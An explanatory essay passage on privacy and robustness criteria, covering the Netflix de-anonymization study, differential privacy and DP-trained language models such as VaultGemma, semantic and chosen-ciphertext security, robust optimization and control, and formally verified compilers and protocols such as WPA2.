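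k-anonymity also requires the publisher to guess what an adversary knows. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, published 100,480,507 film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, with dates but without names, and offered $1 million for a better recommendation system. It told subscribers that even somebody who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data.

Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets* (2008). They picked a random subscriber's record and gave a program a few facts from it, some deliberately inexact or wrong. The program scored every record by how well it matched those facts, giving more weight to films few people had rated. It reported a match only if the highest score exceeded the second highest by more than 1.5 standard deviations of the scores.

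The program could single out 99% of records from eight ratings, even if two were wrong and the dates were off by up to 14 days. For 68% of records, two ratings with dates accurate to within three days were enough. Without dates, it could identify 84% of subscribers from six correct ratings out of eight, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated.

Narayanan and Shmatikov also tested the attack with real outside information, the public ratings of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users. They found two strong matches, 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate, while the gap for nearly all the other users was no more than 2. The test shows that the attack didn't depend on private information, but they had no independent confirmation of the matches, and the sample was too small to show how many subscribers a stranger could have identified.

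k-anonymity couldn't have repaired this release without ruining it. Any film might be one that a colleague had heard the subscriber mention, so the publisher would have had to treat every film as potentially identifying. Most records had no close match anywhere in the data, so making them look alike would have destroyed the patterns that the contestants needed. In the terms used earlier, k-anonymity was a better proxy for privacy than the absence of names, but it protected only against adversaries with the expected knowledge.

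By then Dwork had already proposed a criterion that doesn't depend on what the adversary knows. *Differential privacy* limits how much one person's data can change the output. A randomized procedure *K* is *ε*-differentially private if

*P*(*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* *P*(*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*)

for every pair of databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ only in one person's data, and for every set *S* of possible outputs. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection.

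Setting *ε* to zero would restore full independence. Changing one person's data would then leave the probability of every output the same. Since any database can be turned into any other by changing one person's data at a time, all databases would produce the same distribution of outputs, and the output would be useless. So *ε* measures how far the publisher has relaxed independence. It also constrains every possible output, which rules out the rare full disclosures that a limit on average mutual information allows.

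This criterion doesn't protect Terry Gross's height, since the average for Lithuanian women is nearly the same with or without any one woman's data. In a similar example from NIST's draft, if statistics show that most people named Joe enjoy pumpkin spice lattes, anyone can draw conclusions about a particular Joe. Differential privacy instead guarantees that a person's decision to contribute data makes little difference to what others can learn.

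### Why differential privacy holds against strong adversaries

A survey method called *randomized response* is one of the simplest ways to meet the definition. Each person answers a yes-or-no question truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely with probability 1/4. Someone whose true answer is yes is therefore three times as likely to say yes as someone whose true answer is no. The reverse holds for saying no, so e^*ε* = 3 and *ε* = ln 3, or about 1.1.

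The survey is still useful, even though nobody has to trust the interviewer with a true answer. If the true answer is yes for a share *p* of people, the expected share who say yes is 1/4 + *p*/2. If 40% of 10,000 people say yes, the estimate of *p* is 30%, with a standard error of about one percentage point.

An adversary can't weaken the guarantee by analysing the output, however much computing power they use. If the adversary runs a program on the output that ends in an accusation, the outputs that lead to that accusation form a set *S*, and the definition covers every set of outputs. If the program uses its own random numbers, the same argument applies for each value they can take.

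Outside knowledge doesn't help either. Suppose an insurer knows every other record in a clinic's database and thinks there is a 1% chance that a particular woman is also a patient, which is odds of 1 to 99. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output can multiply these odds by at most e^*ε*. If *ε* = 0.1, the factor is about 1.105, so the insurer's estimate can rise to at most about 1.1%. An insurer that knew less about the other patients might revise its beliefs more, for example on learning that the disease is common in her town, but it would draw almost the same conclusion if her record were missing.

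The total loss from several releases has a known bound. If two procedures use separate random noise, with parameters *ε*₁ and *ε*₂, their combined output has a parameter of at most *ε*₁ + *ε*₂, because the probability ratios multiply. Dwork proves a version of this bound for adversaries who choose each question after seeing earlier answers. If an interviewer asks the same person ten times and the person randomizes afresh each time, the probability ratio can reach 3^10, or 59,049. A publisher can therefore set a limit on the total *ε* and stop answering when it is reached. k-anonymity has no comparable rule, as the two hospital tables show.

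By the same calculation, the factor for a group of *c* people is at most e^(*cε*). At *ε* = 0.1, this limit is about 1.5 for four people and 22,026 for a hundred. The protection has to disappear for large groups, because a database that revealed nothing about them would have no statistical use.

Publishers who hold the true data can use much less noise than randomized response requires. Adding or removing one person changes a count by at most 1, so Dwork adds noise with an average size of 1/*ε*, drawn from a two-sided exponential distribution. At *ε* = 0.1 this typically shifts a count by about 10, which matters little for a city with 50,000 patients but hides the true figure for a village with three. If each person belongs to exactly one row of a table, the publisher can release the whole table with the same amount of noise added to each row, because one person still affects only one count.

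### Limiting the adversary's computing power

Differential privacy relaxes the limit on how much information can leak, but still allows for an adversary with unlimited computing power. Modern encryption instead assumes that the adversary can do only a feasible amount of computation, which lets it avoid the long keys that perfect secrecy requires.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, defined this kind of protection, now called *semantic security*. It requires that anything an adversary can efficiently compute about the message after seeing the ciphertext could also be computed efficiently without the ciphertext. This requirement resembles Dalenius's, but it can be met because the eavesdropper doesn't have the key.

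Goldwasser and Micali objected to earlier encryption systems partly because it isn't enough to show that recovering a whole message is hard. An adversary might still learn half of it, or which of two likely messages somebody sent. If the same message always produces the same ciphertext under a published key, the adversary can encrypt "attack" and "retreat" and compare the results with the ciphertext that was sent. Goldwasser and Micali therefore made encryption random, so that each message has many possible ciphertexts.

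Their scheme encrypts one bit at a time. The recipient multiplies two secret prime numbers and publishes the product. In a toy version, the primes are 3 and 7, the product is 21, and the recipient also publishes 5. To send a 0, the sender squares a random number that shares no factor with 21 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 21, which is always 1, 4 or 16. To send a 1, the sender multiplies the square by 5 before taking the remainder, which gives 5, 17 or 20. The recipient divides the number received by 3. A remainder of 1 means the bit is 0, and a remainder of 2 means it is 1.

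Anybody can find the primes of 21, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way for an ordinary computer to tell the two kinds of ciphertext apart without knowing them. Goldwasser and Micali proved that any efficient method for learning something about the message would also solve that problem. They had to assume that the problem is hard, because nobody has proved that it is.

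Given the published numbers, the scheme's ciphertext completely determines the bit, so the mutual information is far from zero and an adversary with unlimited time could always read the bit. Semantic security is still a stronger criterion because it covers every efficient attack. As with perfect secrecy, two different definitions turned out to be equivalent. Lecture notes from Boston University present a theorem, described there as surprising to many people, that a scheme is semantically secure exactly when no efficient attack can tell encryptions of different messages apart.

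However, semantic security originally covered only an adversary who listens. The toy scheme fails against one who can also send ciphertexts and see how the recipient reacts. Suppose she intercepts 17, multiplies it by 4 and divides the result by 21. The remainder is 5, a different ciphertext for the same bit. If she sends 5 to the recipient and the reaction shows whether it meant 0 or 1, she learns the original bit without finding the primes.

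In such a *chosen-ciphertext attack*, the adversary picks ciphertexts and learns something about how they decrypt. People often considered these attacks theoretical because they seemed to require a victim who would decrypt anything on request. In 1998, Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS* showed that an ordinary error message could be enough for an attack.

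He attacked a common way of using RSA, an encryption method, in which senders padded each message so that its first two bytes were 0 and 2 before encrypting it. In SSL 3.0, a protocol for securing web connections, a server reported an error if a decrypted message lacked the right format. This gave the attacker one bit of information for each ciphertext.

Anyone can multiply an RSA-encrypted message *m* by a chosen number *s* without decrypting it. If the server accepts the new ciphertext, the attacker knows that the remainder of *ms* divided by the public modulus begins with the bytes 0 and 2, which restricts *m* to certain ranges. The attacker then tries more values of *s* until only one range is left, and after that each acceptance roughly halves it. Bleichenbacher estimated that the attack would take about a million ciphertexts for a 1,024-bit modulus. He implemented it and confirmed that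 it worked when given the one-bit answers.

*Chosen-ciphertext security* is a stricter criterion that rules out such attacks. The adversary names two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. She may have any other ciphertexts decrypted, choosing each based on earlier answers. A scheme meets the criterion if she can still do at most negligibly better than guessing which message was encrypted. The toy scheme fails because she can alter the ciphertext as above and have the altered version decrypted.

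### Language models trained with differential privacy

Language models sometimes memorize passages from their training data, including personal information, and an adversary can search for prompts that make a model reproduce them. Filtering the output for known passages would protect only against prompts and passages that someone had anticipated.

Differentially private training limits what the model can learn from any one example. At each step, the training program calculates how each example would change the model, caps the size of that change, and adds random noise to the total. The limit on learning is guaranteed to hold whatever people later do with the model, including training it further on other data, inspecting its internal numbers, or prompting it, even if an adversary searches for better prompts.

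*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. The team trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) as Google's earlier Gemma 2 model. Applying differential privacy only during later fine-tuning would have protected only the much smaller fine-tuning dataset.

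VaultGemma's guarantee has *ε* of at most 2 and a second parameter, *δ*, of at most 1.1 × 10^−10. This common variant of differential privacy adds *δ* to the right-hand side of the definition:

*P*(*K*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^*ε* *P*(*K*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) warns that *δ* is hard to interpret directly and often misread. At worst, the definition permits a procedure that publishes each record in full with probability *δ* and otherwise reveals nothing. VaultGemma's data contain roughly 13 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens, so such a procedure would expose about 1.4 sequences on average. The noise used in training doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way, but the two parameters alone don't rule out such a failure.

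To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it continued with the next 50. They counted exact copies and near copies, which differed by up to 10%. They found some memorization in every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy, but none in VaultGemma. The differential privacy guarantee applies to every prompt, but they tested only one kind, on a small part of the data.

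The protection seems to cost a good deal of capability. The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

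Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 probably overstates how much usefulness is lost to privacy, because VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2. Private training also needs very large batches, so Sinha and colleagues limited each sequence to 1,024 tokens to make batches of about 518,000 sequences feasible.

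*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) compares the factual accuracy of text written by the same three models. On AI topics, the average score was 43.2% for VaultGemma, 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 and well below Gemma 3's 50.4%. A loss of rare facts would be expected, because limiting what the model learns from any one passage also limits what it learns about facts that appear in only a few passages.

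### How a relaxed criterion becomes empty

A procedure can satisfy differential privacy and still protect almost nothing if either *ε* or the *unit of privacy*, meaning whatever counts as one record in the definition, is poorly chosen. The 2023 draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* treats the two together as the most direct measure of a guarantee's strength. The final version is Near, Darais and colleagues (2025).

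The effect of *ε* is exponential. This table extends the example of the insurer who starts with a 1% suspicion:

| *ε* | Largest factor by which the odds can change | Highest level the suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1.1 | 3 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

At *ε* = 10, the definition permits an output that turns a faint suspicion into near certainty.

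Developers may still prefer a large *ε* because a small one can make a system useless. *ScoreShield* (2026) reports tests of private retrieval, in which a language model looks up entries in a database before it answers. In one set of runs, the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 answered 55.5% of questions correctly without privacy protection. With *ε* at 1 or 10, it answered about 40% correctly, below the baseline of about 46%. Accuracy recovered to between 52% and 55% only at *ε* = 100, but a factor of e^100 is no meaningful limit. The 55% result also used *δ* = 0.01. If each of the 22,880 entries counts as one unit, that *δ* alone would permit a procedure that published about 229 of them in full.

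An unsuitable unit can have the same effect even when *ε* is small. Suppose a phone reports its location 100 times a day, with *ε* = 0.1 for each report. If the unit is a single report, the company can advertise *ε* = 0.1. But the owner cares about the whole day, and the guarantee for a day is only *ε* = 10. Reports from many nights could reveal where she lives.

VaultGemma's guarantee treats each sequence of 1,024 tokens as a unit, so it doesn't cover everything the data contain about a person. Sinha and colleagues note that repeated sequences count as separate units, and that the sampling could include the same document up to seven times. For a passage that appears seven times, *ε* is 14, which allows the odds to change by a factor of about 1.2 million. A fact that many websites repeat has even less protection. This is reasonable for public knowledge, which the model is supposed to learn,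 but not for a home address posted on dozens of pages.

Readers often can't check these details. *We Need a Standard* (Dibia, Lu et al., 2026) finds that organizations often don't fully disclose the guarantees behind their systems, and that the guarantees vary greatly. The paper proposes a standard privacy label. A label wouldn't determine which values are acceptable. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final guidelines, told NIST that there is "no simple answer" to how to balance privacy with usefulness.

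A weak guarantee doesn't prove that an attack will succeed, because *ε* is only an upper limit on what the output can reveal. The thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes the gap between strong formal guarantees and practical attacks as an open problem, and notes that the few published attacks don't seem to apply directly to some long-running data releases. An organization may therefore have good reason to think a system with a large *ε* is safe. But most of its confidence comes from the failure of the attacks tried so far, as it did with k-anonymity.

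## Requiring performance under every allowed error in the model

Differential privacy has to hold against every adversary, and engineers impose a similar requirement for errors in their own models. They usually optimize a mathematical model of an aircraft or bridge, rather than the real thing, and build the design that scores best. The model's prediction is a proxy for how the real system will perform and, as with a learned world model, the search tends to select designs whose predicted performance is too high. A stronger criterion requires acceptable performance under every model error in a stated set.

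### Linear programs with slightly wrong data

A *linear program* chooses quantities, such as how much of each product to make, to minimize a cost subject to constraints, with the cost and constraints all expressed as weighted sums of those quantities. In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski examine PILOT4, a linear program with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from NETLIB, a public collection of test problems. One constraint requires a sum to be at least 23.4. In the optimal solution, this sum has one positive term of about 104,958 and seven negative terms that total about −104,935, so it only just reaches 23.4.

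The negative terms have coefficients such as 8.598819, which probably come from measurements or forecasts and are unlikely to be accurate beyond three or four digits. Errors of up to 0.1% in these coefficients can lower the sum by 105, to about −82, a shortfall of 4.5 times the required amount. When Ben-Tal and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of random errors of up to 0.1%, the solution broke the constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases the shortfall was more than 1.5 times the required amount.

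The data may have been nearly right, but the optimal solution multiplied their small errors by huge quantities. The objective did not penalize this, because the large terms cancelled in the model.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, looked for the same fault in 90 NETLIB problems. When they changed the uncertain coefficients by up to 0.01%, the optimal solution in 13 problems broke some constraint by more than 50% of its required value. In six of those, the violation was over 100%, and in PILOT4 it reached 210,000%.

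*Robust optimization* requires each constraint to hold for every allowed value of the data. If each coefficient *a*_j can be off by up to *δ*_j in either direction, and the sum must be at least *b*, the robust constraint is

Σ *a*_j *x*_j − Σ *δ*_j |*x*_j| ≥ *b*

The second sum is the most the errors could subtract. It is 105 for PILOT4's original solution, so that solution fails, and the optimizer has to find one with smaller terms or a larger margin. The new problem is still a linear program, so computers can solve it efficiently.

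Protecting against errors of 0.1% made the objective less than 1% worse in every NETLIB problem. That is a small loss for the protection, but the study is weaker evidence of how often real plans fail, because Ben-Tal and Nemirovski had to guess which coefficients were uncertain. They mainly treated simple fractions as exact and other numbers as estimates.

Robustness can also sacrifice much more performance. *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002) designs an antenna from 40 concentric rings by choosing how strongly to amplify each ring's signal. The goal is a response between 0.9 and 1 in some directions and as little as possible in most others. Without amplification errors, the optimal design keeps the unwanted response to 0.018. With random errors of up to 0.1%, the unwanted response rose to between 97 and 536 in 100 trials. A robust design has an unwanted response of 0.11,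 six times the optimum without errors, but it stays close to that level even with errors of 2%.

### A controller that is optimal on average

A feedback controller repeatedly measures a system and adjusts its input, as a thermostat does with a heater. The *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) method starts from a linear model with normally distributed noise. It finds the controller that minimizes, on average, a combination of squared deviations from the desired state and squared control effort.

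An optimal controller that can measure every variable directly is guaranteed to remain stable even when the system responds only about half as strongly as the model predicts. LQG controllers have to estimate those variables from noisy measurements, and for some time engineers didn't know whether they had a similar guarantee. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that LQG controllers have no guaranteed stability margin.

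His counterexample has two variables:

d*x*₁/d*t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

d*x*₂/d*t* = *x*₂ + *m* *u* + *w*

Here *w* is a random disturbance and *u* is the controller's command. The controller's only input is *x*₁ plus measurement noise. Without control, any deviation grows exponentially. The actuator carries out the command, and *m* is its real strength relative to its strength in the model. The controller is optimal for *m* = 1.

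The design depends on the penalty *q* for deviations and the assumed intensity *σ* of the disturbance, through two numbers:

*f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*) and *d* = 2 + √(4 + *σ*)

Doyle shows that the controlled system can be stable only if both of these expressions are positive:

1 + (1 − *m*)*df*

*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df*

The first expression requires *m* to be less than 1 + 1/(*df*). If *q* and *σ* are both 1, *df* is about 17.9, so an actuator 6% stronger than the model predicts makes the system unstable. If both are 10,000, the system becomes unstable when the actuator is 0.01% stronger than predicted or, by the second expression, 1% weaker. Larger values bring both margins arbitrarily close to zero. Doyle points out that engineers had often increased *q* and *σ* in the hope of making their designs less sensitive.

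The example shows that optimality for the model doesn't ensure a margin, so engineers have to check each design. It doesn't show that every LQG controller is fragile. Doyle also suggested adding fictitious noise to the model during design, which gives up some optimality and may improve robustness.

### Limiting the peak gain

Another approach limits the worst case instead of the average. When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output is a sine wave of the same frequency, scaled by a gain that depends on that frequency. The *H-infinity norm* is the highest gain at any frequency. *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (Kwakernaak, 1993) traces H-infinity control to a 1979 conference paper in which George Zames minimized the peak of the *sensitivity*, the factor by which feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance.

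Peak gains matter for robustness because of the *small-gain theorem*. A loop of two stable systems is stable if the product *r* of their peak gains is below 1. Each trip around the loop multiplies a signal's size by at most *r*, so the original signal and everything that comes back add up to at most 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*) times the original size.

To apply the theorem to a model error, let *L* be the gain of the controller and the modelled system in succession. The sensitivity is *S* = 1/(1 + *L*), and the *closed-loop gain* is *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*). If the real system differs from the model by a relative error *Δ*, the gain *L* becomes *L*(1 + *Δ*), and

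1 + *L*(1 + *Δ*) = (1 + *L*)(1 + *TΔ*)

A stable error can make the loop unstable only if the right-hand side reaches zero at some frequency as the error grows from nothing to its full size. That can't happen if *TΔ* is smaller than 1 in magnitude at every frequency. So if the closed-loop gain peaks at 2, the loop stays stable under any stable relative error below 50%, however the error varies with frequency and whether it strengthens, weakens or delays the response.

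An idealized controller for Doyle's system has exactly this peak. Its command is −4 times the rate of change of the measurement, which gives a closed-loop gain of 4*ω*/(1 + *ω*²) at frequency *ω*, with a maximum of 2 at *ω* = 1. An actuator with exactly half its expected strength makes the system oscillate indefinitely, so 50% is the true limit. But the system stays stable if the actuator is too strong by any amount, so the theorem is stricter than necessary for an engineer who knows the actuator can't be too weak.

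This controller is impractical because differentiating a noisy measurement amplifies the noise, and its LQG cost would be infinite. But it shows that the fragility in Doyle's example comes from the LQG controller rather than the system. With *q* = *σ* = 1, the LQG controller has a peak closed-loop gain of at least 17.9, so a limit of 2 on the peak would have ruled it out.

A stable system can still perform badly. Dahleh and Verghese, in *Robust Stability in SISO Systems*, distinguish robust stability from robust performance, which also requires the system to work acceptably under every allowed error. A model error *Δ* changes the sensitivity from *S* to *S*/(1 + *TΔ*). If *T* is 2 at some frequency and the error there is 40%, the denominator can be as small as 0.2, so disturbances at that frequency can have five times the effect the model predicts.

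### What feedback can't remove

Since *S* + *T* = 1, no controller can make both the sensitivity *S* and the closed-loop gain *T* small at the same frequency. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lectures on Dynamic Systems and Control* explain that models tend to be accurate at low frequencies and less accurate at high ones. Engineers therefore usually suppress disturbances at low frequencies and keep *T* small at high ones. For example, where the model could be wrong by 200%, the small-gain condition requires *T* to be below one half.

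Hendrik Bode found a further limit. If *L* is stable and falls at least as fast as 1/*ω*² at high frequencies, then for any stable closed loop

∫ ln |*S*(*ω*)| d*ω* = 0

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero upwards. Reducing the sensitivity below 1 in one range must therefore raise it above 1 in another, which engineers call the *waterbed effect*. Chen, in *Principles of feedback design*, notes that mechanical systems usually meet the condition on *L*, because motors commonly take a force as input and produce a position. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (2019) cites the control engineer Gunter Stein's name for the law, "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

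Suppose a controller cuts the effect of disturbances to a tenth at all frequencies up to 10 radians per second. This contributes 10 × ln 0.1, or about −23, to the integral. If the controller can spread the compensating increase evenly between 10 and 100 radians per second, the effect of disturbances in that range becomes about 1.3 times as large. If it can spread the increase only between 10 and 20, the effect there becomes ten times as large.

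The trade-off is worse for a system that is unstable without control. *Lecture 16* (Frazzoli, 2011) gives the more general formula, in which the integral equals π times the sum of the growth rates of the unstable modes. Doyle's system has two such modes, each with a growth rate of 1, so the integral is about 6.3 instead of zero. The two factors in the example rise to about 1.4 and 19. An H-infinity design can avoid a sharp peak by spreading the increase over a wide range of frequencies, but widening the range further means controlling the system at frequencies where the model is less reliable.

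### Optimized structures and small imperfections

J. M. T. Thompson and G. W. Hunt described a similar problem in their 1974 article *Dangers of structural optimization*. A thin-walled column can buckle as a whole, or its walls can buckle locally. If one kind of buckling occurs at a lower load, a designer can usually strengthen the column by shifting material to resist it. Simple optimization therefore tends to produce a column in which both kinds occur at the same load. But the two can interact, each making the other easier, so that a slightly bent column fails well below the load calculated for a perfect one.

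In one common type of buckling, the loss of strength grows with the two-thirds power of the size of the imperfection. Manufacturing the structure carefully enough to make the imperfection eight times smaller therefore makes the loss only four times smaller.

The problem still occurs in aircraft design. Zhu, in *Modal nudging and elastic tailoring for blade stiffened wing structures*, minimized the weight of a wing panel that had to carry more than 30 kilonewtons without buckling, and found that the optimized panel was sensitive to imperfections. One response is to minimize imperfection sensitivity together with material cost, as Kouhia, Pajunen and Poutala (2016) do for a simple example in *On optimisation of structures under stability constraints*. This shows the trade-off between the two but doesn't guarantee any particular strength.

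A worst-case requirement can provide such a guarantee, as Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show for unexpected loads. They first designed a frame of thin bars to be as stiff as possible under one intended load. The frame's compliance, a measure of how far it gives way, was 17 times as high under a stray force only 1% as large. They then required stiffness under a set of loads that included the intended one and stray forces of up to 10% of its size. Compliance under the intended load rose by only 0.24%. The highest compliance under any load in the set fell from more than 3,360 times the first frame's compliance under the intended load to 1.003 times that value.

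### Choosing which errors to allow

Under a worst-case criterion, engineers do not have to trust a single model, but they have to judge what set of errors it could have. Schuster (2023), in *Multivariable Robust Control*, makes this the first step of the design procedure, and Ben-Tal and Nemirovski list it as one of the two main challenges of robust optimization. Engineers may base the set on manufacturing tolerances, the accuracy of instruments, or tests that compare the real system with the model at different frequencies. They often add a safety margin as well, such as making a bar 1.2 or 1.5 times as thick as the calculation requires.

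If the set of allowed errors is too large, there may be no design that meets the requirement. For example, no controller can stabilize Doyle's system if the allowed errors include an actuator that doesn't respond at all. Even when a design can meet the requirement, guarding against combinations of errors that almost never occur can be wasteful.

Statistical knowledge can make the set of allowed errors much smaller. Suppose 10,000 errors can each shift a total by up to 1 in either direction. A designer who allows for all of them to point the same way needs a margin of 10,000. Ben-Tal and colleagues prove a bound that puts the chance of a total shift above 744 at less than one in a trillion if the errors are independent and average zero. The smaller margin depends on independence, because one badly calibrated instrument behind all 10,000 numbers could produce the full shift of 10,000.

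Ben-Tal and colleagues acknowledge that a design certain to survive errors of 15% may fail at 15.1%. Engineers can enlarge the set of allowed errors or limit how fast performance deteriorates beyond it. In a second antenna example, Ben-Tal and colleagues compare two designs that allow for 1% errors in the positions of the antenna's elements, one of which also has a limit on its sensitivity to amplification errors. Without any errors, the design with that limit sends 70% of its energy in the wanted direction, and the other sends 84%. With 1% position errors and 3% amplification errors, the design with the limit drops only to 66% on average, while the other drops to 46%.

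Limiting the deterioration in this way requires knowing which quantities might go wrong, though not by how much. It doesn't help with mechanisms the model leaves out, such as corrosion in a frame whose designers considered only stray loads.

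## Checking the assumptions behind a proof

A robust design withstands only the errors its engineers allowed for, and a secrecy proof similarly covers only the signals included in it. Readers discussing Wentworth's post distinguished two mistakes that designers of a secure device can make. The designers may know about a signal but overlook a way of exploiting it, as the engineers did with fourth-order statistics. Or they may overlook the signal itself, such as the vibration of the electronics or a magnetic link between two parts they thought were separate.

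If the radio signal is independent of everything inside the device, an overlooked method of analyzing it does no harm. A proof of independence can't rule out an overlooked signal, but it makes one easier to find. To write the proof, engineers have to state how each component behaves, and they may then notice that a redesigned adder behaves differently for different numbers. If the radio signal reveals the secret despite a valid proof, at least one of the stated assumptions must be false, so they can search for the leak by checking those assumptions.

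### Verified compilers

A compiler translates human-readable code into processor instructions. Developers usually rely on testing to find a compiler's mistakes, but CompCert, a C compiler, has a machine-checked proof that most of its translation steps preserve a program's meaning.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool they built to write random C programs that each have only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If the outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong.

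Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. In GCC and LLVM, the two they tested most, 124 of the 281 bugs were in the middle stage, which rewrites programs to make them faster. CompCert had no bugs in that stage. After about six years of processor time, they couldn't find any mistranslations in the CompCert version under development in early 2011.

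The mistranslations they had found in earlier versions came from outside the proof. Six were in an unverified part of CompCert. One involved the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && *x*). The right-hand side is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but CompCert's translation made it false, apparently by treating −1 as a large positive number.

Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has 16 bits for a number, which is enough for values down to −32,768, but CompCert produced −44,432. The description left out the limit because its writers expected the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject out-of-range values. The assembler did reject them, but the proof was about a processor without the limit, unlike the real PowerPC.

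Csmith's programs didn't use strings, recursion or decimal fractions, so these tests couldn't have found every bug. But the same tests exposed middle-stage bugs in all the other compilers, which is strong evidence that the proof made a difference. CompCert's main developer responded to the reports by extending the proof to some of the code that had failed.

### Verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep data consistent across several servers. Their paper, *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered.

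| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A Verdi server crashed if a client's request arrived in pieces |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could report that an incorrect program was correct |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require a server to carry out each request exactly once |

Chapar is meant to ensure that nobody sees an effect before its cause. One of its algorithms assumes a reliable network, but Chapar used UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network delivered an old update twice, the server applied it again and overwrote a newer one. A client could then read the reply to a request and find that the request had disappeared.

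Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the faulty assumptions were concentrated in a few hundred lines of code where verified and unverified parts meet. This helps show where to test, but it partly reflects where they looked, since they excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier. They also built a testing toolkit that targets these interfaces and detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It would probably do worse on a new system, because they designed it after studying these bugs.

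### A Wi-Fi handshake that was proved secure

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers proved this *four-way handshake* secure in 2005. In *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, Vanhoef describes how he and Frank Piessens broke it in 2017 without learning the key.

The phone installs the key when it receives the third message, then sends the fourth as confirmation. From then on, it encrypts each packet using the key and a packet number, which starts at a fixed value and increases by one with each packet. The encryption is secure only if the phone never uses the same number twice with the same key.

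The attacker sits between the phone and the access point and blocks the fourth message. The access point receives no reply to its third message, so it sends that message again. The phone then reinstalls the same key, which resets the packet number. The phone's next packets repeat numbers it has already used with that key, and the attacker can exploit the repetition much as the Venona analysts exploited reused pads.

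The proof established that the key stays private and that each side knows who the other is, and both remained true during the attack. The proof left out when a device installs the key, so it couldn't rule out installing the same key twice.

Every Wi-Fi device that Vanhoef and Piessens tested was vulnerable to some variant of the attack. Android 6.0 was especially exposed. Its software erased the key from memory after first installing it, as a remark in the Wi-Fi standard suggested, so the second installation used a key made entirely of zeros. Windows and iOS resisted the main attack because they violated the standard by refusing a repeated third message, but a related attack on the key for group messages still worked against them.

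### Proofs that assume less

The first repairs had not been proven to work. Vanhoef and Piessens argued informally that their countermeasures would work, and the standards body IEEE adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers found new variants of the attack that bypassed both.

Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, therefore built a much more detailed model that includes the handshake, the separate exchange for group keys, a sleep mode that earlier attacks had exploited, and the encryption of ordinary data. The attacker controls the whole network. Such models usually assume perfect cryptography, so nobody can read an encrypted message without the key, but in this one the attacker can exploit a repeated packet number.

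The researchers first ran the model without countermeasures and confirmed that it reproduced the known attacks. This check was needed because, with a model too crude to reproduce an attack, they could also "prove" that a useless repair works. With certain later countermeasures in place, they proved that the keys stay secret and that the handshake authenticates both sides. However, the proof treats messages as algebraic terms rather than strings of bits, and it covers only the protocol's design, so a phone with faulty software may still be vulnerable.

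In quantum key distribution, two people create a shared key by sending single particles of light. An eavesdropper who measures the particles disturbs them and causes detectable errors. The early security proofs assumed that the detectors behave as the theory describes. In 2010, physicists showed that an eavesdropper could blind the detectors in commercial systems with bright light and then control what they registered without causing those errors.

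*Device-independent* versions don't assume anything about how the detectors work. Instead, the two people repeatedly test their devices with a game. Each device receives a random bit and must answer with a bit, without communicating with the other device. They win if the answers differ when both inputs are 1, or match in the other three cases. If each device has a fixed answer to each input, they must lose in at least one of the four cases:

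- The first three conditions require the answers to (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) to match, which makes all four fixed answers the same.
- The answers to (1, 1) then match too, but the rules require them to differ.

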